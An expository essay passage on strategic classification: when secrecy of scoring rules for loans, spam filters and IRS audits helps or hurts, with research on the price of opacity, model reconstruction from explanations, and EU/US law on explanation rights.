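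The Jury's best strategy is to expect the changes and set a stricter standard. If the cost of a change depends only on how much more valuable the new features are than the old ones, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets as close as the Jury likes to the best possible result. For general costs, even approximating the best result is NP-hard.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. They hope some published classifiers can perform about as well as secret ones, but accept that others may need secrecy.

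### How secrecy can make a bank less accurate

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, ten at each credit score from 1 to 100. Those who score 50 or more will repay. Each applicant can raise his score by up to 10 points with tricks that don't affect whether he repays, such as opening extra credit cards. He will do so if he thinks it will get him the loan.

A bank that expects this publishes a threshold of 60. Everyone from 50 to 59 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan. Someone at 49 can reach only 59 and doesn't try, so the bank makes no mistakes.

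Suppose the bank keeps the threshold of 60 secret and applicants think it is 57. Those who score 47 to 56 raise their scores to 57, and those who score 57 to 59 do nothing because they expect to pass. The bank refuses them all, including the 100 applicants who originally scored between 50 and 59 and would have repaid.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

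price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's rule and f̂ is what applicants believe the rule to be. The share of applicants the bank misjudges is err(f, f̂) when they respond to their belief and err(f, f) when they respond to the true rule. The price in this case is 10% − 0% = 10 percentage points. The table shows a few other cases.

| Bank's threshold | What applicants believe | Bank's mistakes | Price of opacity |
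|---|---|---|---|
| 60, published | 60 | None | |
| 60, secret | 57 | Refuses 100 who would repay | +10 points |
| 60, secret | 63 | Refuses 30 who would repay | +3 points |
| 50, published | 50 | Accepts 100 who won't repay | |
| 50, secret | 45 | None | −10 points |

The last two rows show that secrecy can also help. A bank that sets its threshold at 50 without accounting for gaming makes 100 bad loans if it publishes the threshold. If it keeps the threshold secret and applicants guess too low, their attempts to game it fail. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases with a negative price.

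"Strategic Classification in the Dark" proves that secrecy must make a bank's decisions less accurate if it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the bank's error rate under a published rule. Suppose the bank misjudges 4% of applicants when the rule is public, and secrecy changes the decision for 10%. Secrecy can correct at most the 4% of decisions that were wrong. The other 6% or more were right under the public rule and become wrong, so the bank loses at least 2 percentage points of accuracy.

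In this model, everyone whose outcome changes is accepted under the published rule but refused under the secret one. If the bank could predict what applicants believed, it could allow for their mistakes when choosing its rule, but keeping the rule secret makes their behaviour harder to predict.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They used six features, such as available credit and length of credit history, and simulated applicants who learnt the rule from other people's results. When each applicant had seen only a few results, keeping the rule secret raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were refused loans they would have got under a published rule. When each had seen 4,096 results, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

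Secrecy also favoured people with useful contacts. The researchers used Prosper's social network to simulate what users could have learnt from people they knew. One woman would have been approved on her true features. But all except one of her contacts had been refused, so she guessed the rule badly, changed her features, and was refused too.

These experiments simulated the gaming and counted borrowers as creditworthy if Prosper had given their request one of its better risk grades, regardless of whether they repaid. The simulated lender also used a rule designed for applicants who know it. The results therefore show that hiding such a rule can make it perform worse, but not that the best secret rule is worse than the best public one.

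### Why this fits borrowers better than spammers

In the loan example, secrecy hurts the bank because it keeps deserving applicants from getting loans. Most people who rewrite a message to get it past a spam filter are spammers, and the filter's owner wants them to fail. If none of the 100 loan applicants between 50 and 59 were going to repay, refusing them would be a success, and the price of opacity would be −10 points. Hardt and colleagues similarly contrast early spam research, which treated the filter's loss as the spammer's gain, with school admissions, where the school and a good student both gain when she is admitted.

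Designing a classifier on the assumption that spammers will know its rule may still help against spam. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam. They assumed that some changes, such as removing a web address, would harm a spammer's interests more than others, such as adding words. With even a small amount of simulated gaming, their classifier was more accurate than an ordinary support vector machine, although they had deliberately made some of these assumptions inaccurate. The owner could use such a classifier whether or not he published it.

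Some honest senders are also in the borrower's position. A shop that sends a newsletter wants to know what will get it blocked, and a wrong guess hurts both the shop and its customers. Since 2024 Google has published requirements for anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. They must authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google began enforcing these requirements more strictly in November 2025. Google doesn't publish the weights its filter gives to words. A spammer can easily add the word "invoice" to a message, but it is much harder to stop recipients from complaining about spam.

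### What an explanation gives away

People who lose a loan or a job because of a classifier often want to know why. Many explanation methods report the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights.

Suppose the four-word filter explained its 0.86 for the prize email by returning 0.146 for "free", 0.195 for "winner", −0.110 for "invoice" and −0.134 for "meeting". Each number is the word's weight multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.122, so the customer can divide by 0.122 to recover all four weights. He can then work out the threshold from the probability. Without the explanation, he needed five queries.

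*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) measured how much access to a target's gradients helps an attacker copy image classifiers, by comparing copies trained on the target's predictions and gradients with copies trained on its predictions alone.

| Target model | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
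| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, small colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

Gradients helped less with two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, where they reduced the number of queries by a factor of ten. Gradients hardly helped when the attacker used ResNet-18 to copy VGG11. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered versions of each image, which makes explanations easier to read, gave the target almost no protection.

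Milli and colleagues also proved that, for networks with a single hidden layer of h ReLU neurons, the number of queries an attacker needs grows roughly as h log h if the attacker receives gradients, regardless of the number of input features. If the attacker receives only predictions, the number of queries is also multiplied by approximately the number of features.

The experiments measured the copies' accuracy rather than their agreement with the original, so they don't show how useful the copies would be for evading detection. An owner can also explain a decision without revealing gradients.

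### What the law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the GDPR entitles people in this position to an explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

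A company can't refuse access merely by calling the information a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. The EU Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

An explanation of what would have changed the result reveals less than a gradient, but it still gives away part of the scoring rule. "You would have been approved with €200 more income a month" means that the same applicant with €200 more would be exactly on the threshold. If a score is a weighted sum of six features, six such statements about different applicants are generally enough to work out the relative weights, provided the figures are exact. One applicant wouldn't have enough information, but applicants can pool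 their explanations. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret score of the credit bureau SCHUFA. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria that consumers would be able to check.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to explain how they moderate content. A service that removes a user's post normally has to give reasons and disclose whether it used automated tools. This duty doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which includes much of what people call spam. Services also have to report how accurate their automated moderation is, which lets outsiders judge the results without seeing the rules.

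Platforms that recommend content must publish the main parameters of their recommender systems and explain why some matter more than others, but they don't have to publish the weights. Regulators can demand a fuller explanation from the largest platforms. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between judging applicants and catching cheats. It treats credit scoring as high-risk, which brings a right to an explanation, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

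American law explicitly protects the secrecy of one set of detection rules. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns to decide which to audit. Congress changed the law in 1981, after a federal appeals court sided with Susan and Philip Long, who had requested data behind the selection standards. No law now requires the IRS to disclose the standards, or the data it uses to set them, if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

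The IRS's rules for selecting audits will probably stay secret longer than a spam filter's. A taxpayer normally files one return a year, may wait a long time to learn whether the IRS will audit it, and can't tell which entry prompted an audit. Tax advisers see more cases, but still far fewer than a spammer with a test account.

Keeping the IRS rules secret can also make unequal treatment harder to detect. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, who had access to confidential tax data, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Outsiders couldn't easily have found this from public information. Giving vetted researchers access let them check the system without telling tax evaders how to avoid an audit.

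### Which rules each argument covers

Kerckhoffs argued that a system should be designed as if attackers knew how it worked, and his argument applies to every detection rule. It supports publishing the rules most strongly when the features they use are hard to fake, as with authenticated mail and low complaint rates. It also applies to software on customers' computers, where the owner of the rules can't count on keeping them secret for long.

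The argument that secrecy delays attackers applies to rules based on signals that attackers can easily change, such as the words in an email, when the owner controls the server and changes the rules often. Swire's hidden camera example applies to rules that select people for later investigation, because an attacker gets little feedback, and gets it late. The harm from secrecy matters most when rules affect people who may deserve a favorable decision, such as borrowers and students, who also have the strongest legal claim to an explanation.

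One organisation may need several of these policies. A bank can tell an applicant which debts lowered his credit score, while keeping secret the signs that make it suspect a forged payslip.
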